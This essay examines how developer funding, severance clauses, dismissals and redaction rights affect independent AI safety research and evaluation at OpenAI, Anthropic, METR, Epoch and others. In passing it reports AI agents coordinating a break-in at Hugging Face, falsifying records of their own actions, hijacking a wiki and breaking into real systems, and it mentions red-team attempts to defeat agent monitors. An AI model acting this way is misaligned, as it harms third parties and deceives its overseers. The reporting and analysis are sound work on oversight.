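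The New York Times reported similar complaints in April 2026. *AI Politics 13*, Saunders's commentary on that report, lists five studies that anonymous sources said Lehane had killed or sidelined. They dealt with AI's environmental impact, differences in ChatGPT use between men and women and between city and country, its influence on users' career decisions, and long-run economic forecasts. Lehane did not deny that OpenAI had given some research lower priority. "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics," he said.

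Saunders may go too far in treating all five as suppressed research. Some of the studies may have stopped before they had any results. If so, Lehane was choosing which questions to study, as every research manager does. But for a company that wants to avoid bad news, stopping a study early is safer than hiding its findings later. One of the anonymous sources described a rule against publishing about a problem until OpenAI had a solution. Such a rule would delay publication longest on the hardest problems, where outside help would be most useful.

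None of the five studies was about catastrophic risk, and OpenAI's safety researchers work on other teams. The evidence that public relations staff influence what OpenAI publishes is therefore stronger for economics research than for safety research.

#### Promises not to criticise

A severance agreement can keep researchers quiet after they leave. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. When the terms became public that May, Sam Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company dropped the clause and released former staff from it, except where the promise was mutual.

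Anthropic had put similar clauses in some severance agreements and began removing them after the criticism of OpenAI. One of its co-founders said that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention the clause, and that the company would not enforce it against anyone who raised safety concerns. Former employees say the agreements clearly forbade them to reveal the clause, and that Anthropic turned down at least one request to change it.

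A former employee's promise not to criticise a company is much more harmful when it is secret, because readers who don't know about it will probably take the silence as a sign that the person had nothing bad to report. Readers who know about the promise can disregard the silence.

#### Three dismissals over contact with outsiders

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact when it investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He says OpenAI told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni says he heard that he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI fired her for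 opening an executive's email, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI responded that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company told NPR that all three had broken the rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo, it said it did not dismiss people for raising concerns.

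The researchers dispute that the policies were clear. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the company was making up its rules for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along. Balesni said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and had kept his managers informed. Wang said she had access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, had already asked IT to remove that access, and reported her mistake within minutes.

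Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing what the three shared. Even if the dismissals were justified, they could make OpenAI's remaining staff more guarded with evaluators. Employees who don't know what they may share will tend to share less than they are allowed to, and evaluators will never learn what was left out. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups, and OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations.

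Staff who want to talk to an evaluator have little legal protection. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, said that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or raise a problem inside the company. He knew of no law that protects disclosures to private groups and thought there probably shouldn't be one (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). An OpenAI employee who believes METR has missed something would therefore be protected if they told a regulator, but probably not if they told METR.

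### What outside evaluators can publish

METR had no right to publish its findings when it first tested frontier models. It has said that nobody should regard its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as an audit. Confidentiality agreements covered all of that work, METR's access was too limited for a proper evaluation, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had formally committed to taking the results into account before release.

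Much more now reaches the public. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and summaries of its pre-release tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Its staff also spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents, and later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, finding new vulnerabilities both times. METR published the OpenAI results on 22 October, so the dismissals three weeks earlier had not ended that relationship, though Balesni had feared they might.

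The developers' power over the text has varied from one piece of work to the next:

| METR's work | What the developer could do | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's report on automated R&D, May 2026 | Ask for redactions, or veto the whole review | Neither |
| *Frontier Risk Report* on four developers, 2026 | Decide which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose | Removed some supporting detail; its comments led to minor edits |
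| Investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, August 2026 | Redact anything non-public except the scope and terms of the work | Removed some figures and limited quotation; its comments led to changes in emphasis and tone |

METR said in a thread, reproduced in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, that the four developers in the *Frontier Risk Report* had no editorial control. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR told them the draft was for notice, not approval. This arrangement is clearly better than a veto. But nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public, so a right to redact non-public information can still cover most of the evidence.

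METR's main protection is its statement on whether the developer removed anything important. The developer can still remove an important fact, but it can't easily conceal the removal. However, METR decides what counts as important. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR acknowledged that the companies had removed some interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it had not always mentioned this. A reader trying to reach a different conclusion might have wanted those details.

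#### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face investigation is a good test of these terms because its findings were embarrassing for OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another but found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined the attack. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records METR examined contained small falsifications. OpenAI could have refused access to outside investigators and had the power to redact the report, but it let METR investigate and left these findings in.

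OpenAI was also willing to extend the work. Two people from METR and one from Redwood had planned to spend two days on site. When they complained in their drafts about gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. They ended up with about 1,300 full records of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

OpenAI set the period that the investigation covered, which ended on 13 July. The agreed scope left out earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and how well the company had handled its own inquiry. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 quotations in the public version, and METR paraphrased others. Paraphrases are harder for readers to check, since a dispute over an agent's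 motives may depend on its exact words.

METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It wrote that it relies on good working relationships with developers, and that it knew a report like its own could discourage them from inviting investigators in future. METR acknowledged that this affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, but it stood by its conclusions.

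The same concern affected the *Frontier Risk Report*. METR let participants drop out without public notice (a "silent exit option"), so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left. METR was also fairly reluctant to contest redactions and sometimes held back an unflattering claim. It deserves credit for disclosing all this. The disclosure is also the best available evidence that a developer can soften an evaluator's report without giving it any money, because the evaluator hopes to be asked back.

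A commenter on the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* accused OpenAI of demanding very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted AI developers to give investigators the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States. That board has a legal right to its evidence, so it does not need an airline's goodwill to investigate the next crash. METR had no such right and probably got about as much as it could by negotiating.

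Confidentiality also limits checking within METR. Only the researchers who work on an evaluation may see what an unreleased model writes, and everyone refers to the model by a codename, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026). These are sensible precautions against leaks, but if the two or three people who see the evidence misread it, nobody else may be able to catch the mistake. Other confidentiality terms are harder to justify, such as the one that at first kept Epoch AI from disclosing that OpenAI had paid for one of Epoch's benchmarks.

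### Does a shareholder's grantee pull its punches?

Groups that work from public information avoid all these terms. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how well AI companies manage risk, is a useful case because its main funder is reportedly Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic shareholder. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article about safety funding, Anthropic's score fell from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. If Tallinn's funding had made SaferAI lenient toward Anthropic, one would expect the score to have held steady or risen.

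The article is a weak source. It counts three downgrades, but its three scores can show only two. It also describes $37.8 billion as roughly seven times $336 million, but it is more than 100 times as much. If the last score is an "equivalent", SaferAI had presumably changed its scale by then, so the fall from 1.9 to 1.7 could reflect new criteria rather than a harsher view of Anthropic.

Anthropic also came first every time. An investor may care more about rank than about the score, since customers and regulators choose between companies. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and advises on the rating method, and it found no published conflict-of-interest policy. Neither fact makes the ranking wrong, and Anthropic may have had the best policies of a poor group. The Future of Life Institute also ranked Anthropic first in its July 2025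 index, but Tallinn co-founded that organisation too, so the agreement is not much of a check.

SaferAI's low scores show that a group funded largely by an Anthropic shareholder can criticise the company in public. They are weaker evidence of how Anthropic's staff would treat a critic, because Tallinn has funded even harsher ones. SaferAI publishes its method, so a group without money from any developer's shareholders could repeat the ratings and see whether Anthropic still comes first.

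### Developers that publish bad news about themselves

Anthropic often publishes findings that make its products look bad. In September 2026 it released an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. It concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. The four incidents did not include another that British government testers reported.

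Earlier in the year, Anthropic published research on people who let Claude make personal decisions for them and later regretted it. In an Anthropic experiment, junior engineers who used its coding tool finished not much faster than those who didn't, and understood their work less well. Saunders contrasts Anthropic's handling of this research with OpenAI's handling of comparable studies. He also notes that Anthropic's reputation rests partly on publishing bad results, and that one of its internal staff surveys became public only through a leak.

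The studies of regret and lost understanding are probably better evidence of openness than the report on the break-ins. Any of the organisations whose systems Claude had entered could have disclosed the break-ins first, whereas nobody outside Anthropic would have noticed if the study of regret had never appeared. Both kinds of publication, along with OpenAI's cooperation with METR, are evidence against the idea that developers suppress everything unwelcome.

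However, outsiders cannot tell from a company's published findings how many others it has withheld. According to Nolan, OpenAI knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki, and disclosed it only after independent researchers had found out. During those months, outsiders could not have learned of the hijacking from anything OpenAI had published. OpenAI has since conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosure, and by the start of October it had alerted more than 100 organisations to misaligned activity by its agents.

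Comparing developers by their publications can be misleading because readers can't see how many studies were withheld. Suppose two companies each publish ten studies in a year that reflect badly on their models, but the first ran ten such studies and the second ran forty. They look equally open, although the second withheld three-quarters of its unfavorable studies. If the second had published twelve, it might have looked more open than the first while withholding twenty-eight.

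### What a record of planned studies would add

If researchers had to register each study before starting it, an AI register could show how many studies a developer starts, as drug regulators' files did for antidepressant trials. Each entry would state the question, the model, the main measurement and who had the power to stop publication. An outside body would need to hold the entries so that nobody could delete one after seeing the results.

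Developers would object that the entries could reveal their plans. The register could keep sensitive entries sealed for a fixed period, perhaps the six months that DeepMind already imposes on some papers. It could also refer to unreleased models by codename, as METR does. The total number of entries could still be public from the first day.

After a few years, anyone could compare how often a developer published its studies of its models' benefits and its studies of their dangers. If it published 80% of the studies of benefits and 40% of the studies of dangers, it would have to explain the gap. The gap would not prove suppression, because studies of dangers may be harder to finish and some of their results would help criminals. An auditor could read the unpublished studies to check the developer's explanation.

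A register would miss any study that managers turned down before it began, and part of the complaint about Lehane may be about such studies. It also would not suit exploratory work well, because researchers often don't know what they are measuring until they are halfway through. It would be easiest to start with the evaluations that developers use to decide whether a model is safe to release, because developers have to plan those anyway.

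Nobody plans incidents like the one at the German wiki, so they need a different kind of record. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants developers to log their agents' misbehaviour systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious cases, or at least review the company's own inquiry. Someone outside the company would need access to the log, because OpenAI already knew about the wiki incident and a private log would not have made it public.

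## Does developer money make research less believed?

The best-known experiment on whether readers discount research because of who funded it comes from medicine. In *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) sent summaries of trials of three invented drugs to 503 American specialists in internal medicine, and 269 replied. Each summary described a trial of high, medium or low rigour, based on features such as its size, blinding and dropout rate. Each also carried a randomly chosen funding statement that named a drug company, the National Institutes of Health (NIH, the American government's medical research agency) or no funder.

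The doctors recognised good methods, and their odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were about three times as high after a high-rigour trial as after a medium-rigour one (odds ratio 3.07). But compared with naming no funder, disclosing company funding lowered their rating of a trial's rigour (odds ratio 0.63), their confidence in its results (0.71) and their willingness to prescribe the drug (0.68). Willingness to prescribe was lower still when company funding was compared with NIH funding (0.52). An odds ratio of 0.68 turns a 50% chance into about 40%, and one of 0.52 turns it into 34%. Part of the gap between company and NIH trials therefore came from doctors favouring public funding, which NEJM Clinician notes drew the most confidence of the three disclosures.

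The doctors discounted company trials by about as much when the methods were strong as when they were weak. This worried Kesselheim and colleagues, who thought a trial's rigour, "not its funding disclosure, should be a primary determinant of its credibility" (quoted in Petrie-Flom Center, 2012). *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on NEJM's own blog, took the doctors' side.

The drug evidence supports the doctors' scepticism, because sponsored trials favoured the sponsor even when their methods were sound. A doctor who reads a summary of a flawless trial may not learn that the company ran two others and published neither. It is therefore reasonable to trust rigorous-looking sponsored work somewhat less, though the experiment can't show whether the doctors lowered their trust by the right amount.

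The study may also overstate how suspicious doctors are in practice. According to the NEJM post, the participants knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding disclosure. People who know that researchers are measuring their scepticism about money may well show more of it.

Two other randomised experiments found much less of an effect. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists read about a trial of a fictitious antipsychotic, and disclosing industry funding did not change how reliable or relevant they found it. They were more critical of the trial when its result was positive, regardless of who had funded it. Psychiatrists who took company money or received visits from drug representatives found the trial more credible, while those with more research experience found it less credible. *Reporting funding source or conflict of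 interest in abstracts*, an experiment with general practitioners, found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on their confidence. Doctors often say they distrust industry research, but the Dutch study in particular suggests that many of them judge it much like any other research.

### How AI researchers see company evidence

Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment with AI research, showing people the same paper under different funders. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a survey of 93 AI safety and ethics researchers and 17 follow-up interviews. It mainly examines why the field so seldom does research with human subjects, but several interviewees brought up the companies.

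A policy manager at a nonprofit said that developers have business reasons to make their models look extremely robust, and complained that people believe them anyway on the grounds that "the AI labs have the best scientists". Two academics also questioned the rigour or neutrality of industry research. By contrast, another interviewee thought AI safety researchers were prejudiced against traditional universities, assuming that good work seldom comes from them.

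These are a few opinions from people Bo and colleagues recruited mostly through one conference, and only one of the 17 interviewees worked in industry. The policy manager's worry does fit the high citation rates of company-funded papers at AI conferences. Researchers may cite a paper without believing it, but if they heavily discounted company-funded research, its citation rates would probably show some sign of that.

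### When a discount is rational

How much to discount a funded study's finding depends on how likely its authors were to reach that finding even if it were false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an outside group tests a model that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. An independent tester calls 90% of safe models safe, but also 20% of unsafe ones. A conflicted tester, one with a tie to the developer, calls 95% of safe models safe and 60% of unsafe ones. The table shows the results if each tests 100 safe and 100 unsafe models.

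| Tester and verdict | Safe models | Unsafe models | What the verdict implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, "safe" | 90 | 20 | 82% likely to be safe |
| Conflicted, "safe" | 95 | 60 | 61% likely to be safe |
| Independent, "unsafe" | 10 | 80 | 89% likely to be unsafe |
| Conflicted, "unsafe" | 5 | 40 | 89% likely to be unsafe |

The independent tester gives 110 "safe" verdicts, of which 90 (82%) are right, while the conflicted tester gives 155, of which only 95 (61%) are right. Multiplying the starting odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often a verdict occurs when it is true than when it is false, gives the same result. For a "safe" verdict, the ratio is 90/20, or 4.5, for the independent tester and 95/60, or about 1.6, for the conflicted one. For an "unsafe" verdict, the ratio is 8 for both testers.

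An "unsafe" verdict from the conflicted tester is as reliable as one from the independent tester. The conflicted tester behaves like an independent one who changes half of all "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", which removes correct and incorrect warnings at the same rate. If the conflicted tester instead said "unsafe" only when the evidence was overwhelming, its criticism would deserve more weight than an independent tester's. With 40 correct warnings and one false alarm, its "unsafe" verdicts would be right 98% of the time.

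The conflicted tester says "safe" about 1.4 times as often as the independent one, while Cochrane found that sponsored medical studies reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often as other studies. The tester in the example is therefore somewhat more biased than the average sponsored medical study, even if bias explains the whole difference in medicine, which it probably doesn't. A reader with no better information about a developer's evaluator might start with a discount a little smaller than the table implies.

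Dismissing the conflicted tester altogether is a serious mistake, mainly because it means ignoring the tester's warnings. A regulator who ignores all developer-funded research still sees a 50% chance that the tester is right after a "safe" verdict, slightly below the 61% that the evidence supports. The loss is much larger after an "unsafe" verdict, when the regulator also stays at 50% but the correct figure is 89%.

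A funding tie justifies distrust only of findings that suit the funder, and only as far as the reader has to take them on trust. Jaan Tallinn's money is therefore no reason to doubt METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report in 2026. It is a small reason to doubt METR's agreement that the risk was very low, and a smaller one where outsiders can check METR's reasons. Treating the tie as a refutation is dismissal by association. David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture can lead to this when people use it to reject an argument for regulation without examining the argument.

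### FrontierMath

In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored just over 25%, while earlier models had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). The FrontierMath paper first acknowledged OpenAI's support in a new version that appeared the same day.

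A contractor on the project complained the next month in a forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems, and the contractor alleged that Epoch had not told them about OpenAI's role, The Decoder reports. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in reply, saying that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing the source of the money until around the launch of o3 and that Epoch should have negotiated harder.

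Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a final 50, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It asked before the November announcement but got permission only shortly before OpenAI unveiled o3. However, the contract did not stop Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, so Epoch and OpenAI were both responsible for the secrecy.

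Besiroglu said OpenAI had promised verbally not to train its models on the problems. Critics wanted the promise in writing, although one contributor doubted that anyone could check whether OpenAI had kept it. Critics also pointed out that OpenAI could benefit without training on the problems. It could test many experimental models on them, see which changes raised the score and keep those. Rival developers could not do the same, because Epoch may not share the questions without OpenAI's written permission. This worried some critics more than the possibility of cheating, because people who had hoped to help the world notice dangerous progress might have helped speed it up.

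Epoch's lead mathematician thought that the o3 score was genuine and that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about it, but said Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested o3 on problems OpenAI had not seen. Epoch was still preparing those problems, the mathematician said, although Besiroglu's apology had implied that the set already existed. One commenter who accepted much of the criticism still thought FrontierMath did more good than harm, because the public needs to know how fast AI is improving. Another asked why anyone should care if OpenAI had exaggerated, since false results would hardly bring dangerous AI closer.

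Readers had good reason to discount OpenAI's own score, especially when comparing it with the scores of rivals that had never seen the problems. They had much less reason to distrust the problems themselves. Mathematicians who didn't know OpenAI was paying could hardly have tilted their questions in its favour, so the secrecy, though it wronged them, removed one possible source of bias. Epoch was also free to test any company's models and publish the results.

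Several people in the discussion objected more to the concealment than to the money. One wrote that neither OpenAI's funding nor its access was a problem, but that hiding them would make people trust Epoch less in future. In the example of the invented testers, a reader who thinks there is an even chance that a tester has an undisclosed tie would put the probability of safety at 70% after a "safe" verdict, even if the tester is in fact independent. If the reader knew the tester was independent, the probability would be 82%. Commenters soon asked whether Epoch's next benchmark, on using computers, had similar terms. An Epoch employee guessed that the benchmark would stay private but declined to promise that. Epoch did promise to tell all future contributors about industry funding and access before they took part.

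### A youth institute that tests its funders' products

The Youth AI Safety Institute disclosed its developer money from the start. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that advises families on technology, runs the institute and lists Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest among the institute's funders, along with the Walton Family Foundation and several financiers. The institute began in 2026 with an annual budget of $20 million, according to a CNN report carried by KRDO. It acknowledges on its website that some funders make AI products it tests. It says it alone is responsible for its standards and evaluations and has complete editorial independence over what it publishes.

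The institute depends on being believed, because most parents won't rerun a safety test on a chatbot and have to rely on the rating. Gruber (2026) quotes its head of public engagement, whose job is to turn research on children and AI into something that parents, teachers and policymakers can use.

In June 2026, Bella DeVaan, who studies the giving of the very rich at the Institute for Policy Studies, made the general case against such arrangements. "The fox can't guard the henhouse," she told the AP in a story published by Fortune (Gamboa, 2026, *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits*). She was talking about a different Anthropic donation and wanted governments to do their own research on AI's harms, but her argument applies here too. A promise of editorial independence stops a funder from rewriting a report, but the funder can still refuse to renew its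 grant after an unfavorable one.

Common Sense Media's ratings can be used to argue both for and against the idea that it favours its funders. Tech Policy Press reports that it has called Claude a "moderate risk", ChatGPT-5 and Google's Gemini product for schools "high risk", and Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, an "unacceptable risk". The mildest of these ratings went to a funder's product and the harshest to a product from a company that isn't on the list of funders. But OpenAI's product got the same rating as Google's, although the OpenAI Foundation is a funder and Google is not. Grok's rating also has an obvious explanation other than funding, since it had produced sexualised images of women and children at users' request.

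The pattern covers only four products and has several plausible explanations, so it is very weak evidence about bias. A better test is possible because Common Sense Media was already publishing ratings before it set up the institute. If, compared with those earlier ratings, the institute became more lenient toward Anthropic's and OpenAI's products relative to Google's and xAI's, there would be reason to suspect its funding.

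In the meantime, a parent can mostly trust the "high risk" rating for ChatGPT, because any error would be against a funder's interests. The "moderate risk" rating for Claude warrants a little skepticism. Anthropic and OpenAI are also competitors, so pressure from one would partly offset pressure from the other when the institute compares their chatbots. But both companies would prefer the same answer on whether children should use chatbots at all, so readers should be most careful about the institute's conclusions on that question, and funding from outside the industry would help the institute most there.

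### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a large group of public figures declared in *The MisAnthropic Statement* that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The statement accuses the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, staff and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. The signatories range from the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl to Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

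The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, began advising xAI, an Anthropic competitor, in 2023. The statement lists him only as director of CAIS, and it is unclear whether he still advised xAI in November 2026. Another prominent signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded xAI and now runs a different AI company.

A tester's tie to a rival developer is a reason to discount its "unsafe" verdicts instead of its "safe" ones. Suppose a tester with friends at a competing developer turns half of its "safe" verdicts into "unsafe" ones. With the same invented error rates as before, it would call 90 of 100 unsafe models unsafe, but also 55 of 100 safe ones. Its "unsafe" verdicts would be right 62% of the time, down from 89%. Someone who thinks that Hendrycks wants xAI to win has as much reason to be cautious about CAIS's criticism of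 Anthropic as about an Anthropic shareholder's praise of the company.

The financial tie was weak, however. Hendrycks told TIME that the xAI job paid $1 a year and came with no shares, to avoid conflicts of interest. In November 2024 he also became an adviser to Scale AI, which labels training data for AI companies, for $12 a year and no shares, according to Fortune (2024). Hendrycks could still feel loyal to xAI or want to keep his influence there. But the medical evidence links bias to financial interests more than to other ties, so an adviser with token pay and no shares should worry readers less than a shareholder.

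Hendrycks's other public positions don't look much like a campaign for xAI. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that days after the statement appeared, he called for a general pause in training frontier models. That would bind xAI too, although so would the pause proposed in the 2023 letter that Musk signed. The statement's introduction also says that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race.

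A defender of Anthropic could reasonably ask why the organisers named only one company, when xAI got a worse grade in the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 safety index and would have been an easier target. The organisers say that Anthropic is the only one of these companies that presents itself as a safety company, so only Anthropic can mislead people in this way. That is a fair reason to single it out. But signatories had only to agree with what the statement says about Anthropic, and they could do so while thinking xAI worse. Their number and variety are therefore evidence for the criticism but not for the choice of target, and an organiser's loyalties would have the most effect on that choice.

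Readers can check much of the criticism of Anthropic regardless of the critics' loyalties. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, summarises the charges that CAIS made in its announcement. One charge, that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause from the Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, is a matter of record. CAIS also charged that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Readers can check these claims against the company's prospectus and the changes it asked legislators to make. "Not a safe AI company" is a judgement, so readers can reasonably give more weight to their opinion of the critics when assessing it.

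Several signatories also had reasons to keep quiet. Geoffrey Irving co-founded Resolution, which has a large grant from Coefficient Giving, a funder with close personal ties to Anthropic. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of Tallinn's grantees. If a critic should be discounted for having friends at xAI, then by the same reasoning these signatures deserve more weight than those of people who risked nothing by signing.

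The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) made itself needlessly easy to dismiss by understating its role in a public statement. Its *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced that CAIS had "joined" a coalition in signing the statement, but its newsletter six days later said it had led the effort. Readers of the first announcement would not have learned that the organisation leading the effort had a director who had advised a competitor of Anthropic. CAIS can fairly be criticised for this, but the criticism has no bearing on whether Anthropic weakened its pledges.

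## Which safeguards keep funded research independent?

Two of the best-known outside evaluators of AI models have opposite rules about taking developers' money. METR accepts none, while Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against the people who use them, charges developers a market rate. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should earn a fair fee, as their counterparts in older industries do, at least until the field finds a better way to pay them.

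### The rules now in use

The table lists common ties and any published rules on them. Apollo has published only part of its policy, so it may have internal rules where the table is marked "not stated".

| Tie | METR | Apollo Research | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee for an evaluation | Refuses | Charges the market rate, but refuses pay that depends on the outcome | Accenture takes Anthropic's money |
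| Other grants or investment from a developer | Refuses | Refuses if it evaluates the developer or expects to | The Youth AI Safety Institute accepts grants and names the donors |
| Gifts from a developer's staff | Refuses; once accepted them within limits | Not stated | Anthropic had not settled by February 2026 whether they disqualify a reviewer |
| Money from a developer's shareholder | Accepts, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Not stated | Tallinn is reportedly SaferAI's main funder |
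| Free use of models | Accepts and discloses | Not stated | Anthropic offers credits to safety researchers |
| Staff with a financial interest in the developer | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest | Takes the person off that evaluation | Anthropic wants reviewers to hold none of its shares |
| Friends and partners at a developer | Discloses what it cannot avoid | Not stated | Coefficient Giving may inform the other approvers, add an independent reviewer or recuse the person |

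Apollo's ban on outcome-dependent pay stops a developer from offering a bonus for favorable findings, but a developer that dislikes a report can still hire someone else next time, and evaluators know this. Apollo does at least refuse other grants and investments from its clients. In January 2026, however, it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, which can sell shares. Its published norms rule out investment by the developers it evaluates but don't cover investors who own a lot of Anthropic or OpenAI stock.

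METR refuses donations made "by or at the direction of" frontier developers' employees, according to its *Why donate?*. The phrase "at the direction of" covers grants that Anthropic's staff recommend through donor-advised funds. But an employee who gives to a pooled fund and lets its managers choose the grantees hasn't directed a grant to METR, and METR lists Longview Philanthropy's pooled funds among its supporters. The ban's wording also seems to leave out former employees who kept their shares. METR could close the pooled-fund gap by asking each fund what share of its money came from developers' staff.

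Tallinn's money is too small a part of METR's income to matter much. METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to mid-August 2026. The $548,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed for METR in 2025 is less than 1% of that.

All these rules apply to a minority of the testing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations themselves. A small set of recurring outside groups ran the rest, and in some cases a developer had funded a group that helped evaluate its models. These groups' funding was also more concentrated than expected by chance. The map includes only disclosed ties, so there may be more.

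### Anthropic's standard for its reviewers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy bars outside reviewers who have a financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's February 2026 revision, wanted a stricter test that ruled out any connection that could bias a reviewer or appear to. He was not sure who could serve under it, partly because of the donations expected from Anthropic's staff and partly because he thought government agencies would be reluctant to publicly judge one company's practices.

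METR's ban on staff gifts addresses much of this worry about money, but not friendships. An organisation will struggle to hire people who have deep knowledge of frontier models but no friends at Anthropic. Anthropic may therefore have to relax the stricter test in practice, in which case it should say which connections it accepted and why.

The policy requires outside review only above a very high capability threshold. Karnofsky explained that Anthropic had little experience with such reviews and that a mistake could be damaging. A reviewer would gain authority from being chosen by Anthropic and having access to confidential evidence. If the reviewer then judged the company unreasonably, Anthropic could hardly defend itself without revealing that evidence. He conceded that the threshold should ideally be somewhat lower, and that it was set so high partly because the company had not had time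 to refine it.

His point about confidential evidence is fair, but reviewers face a similar problem. A reviewer who has signed a nondisclosure agreement can't publish the documents that would show that an unreasonable developer is wrong.

Anthropic has gone further than its policy requires, with five METR reviews by November 2026. But the company chooses its reviewer, decides who counts as impartial, and can rewrite the policy, as it did when it removed the commitment to pause. Its promise of outside review therefore deserves about as much weight as its other revisable promises.

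### Standards for more than one company

The AI Evaluator Forum published a common standard, AEF-1, in December 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises its main conditions. Evaluators must at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally to examine its internal workings. They also need enough computing power and time to explore, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results. An evaluator could meet all these conditions and still depend on one developer's money. AEF-1 has a separate checklist meant to catch such ties, but Bak-Coleman found that it could miss recent and future jobs at a developer.

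Adan and colleagues also point out that AEF-1 covers one evaluation at a time and assumes the evaluator already has access. In the twelve African evaluation projects they examined, local researchers were at most partly independent when they designed the tests but someone else controlled the computing power, funding or model access. This is true partly by definition, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

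Their way of classifying resources is more useful here. They treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, since the donor can't withdraw it during the funded period, but free credits from a provider as only partly under its control. By this measure, METR's free tokens, which a developer could stop providing at any time, are a greater weakness than its grant from Tallinn's fund. The classification doesn't account for renewal, which is when a donor has the most power.

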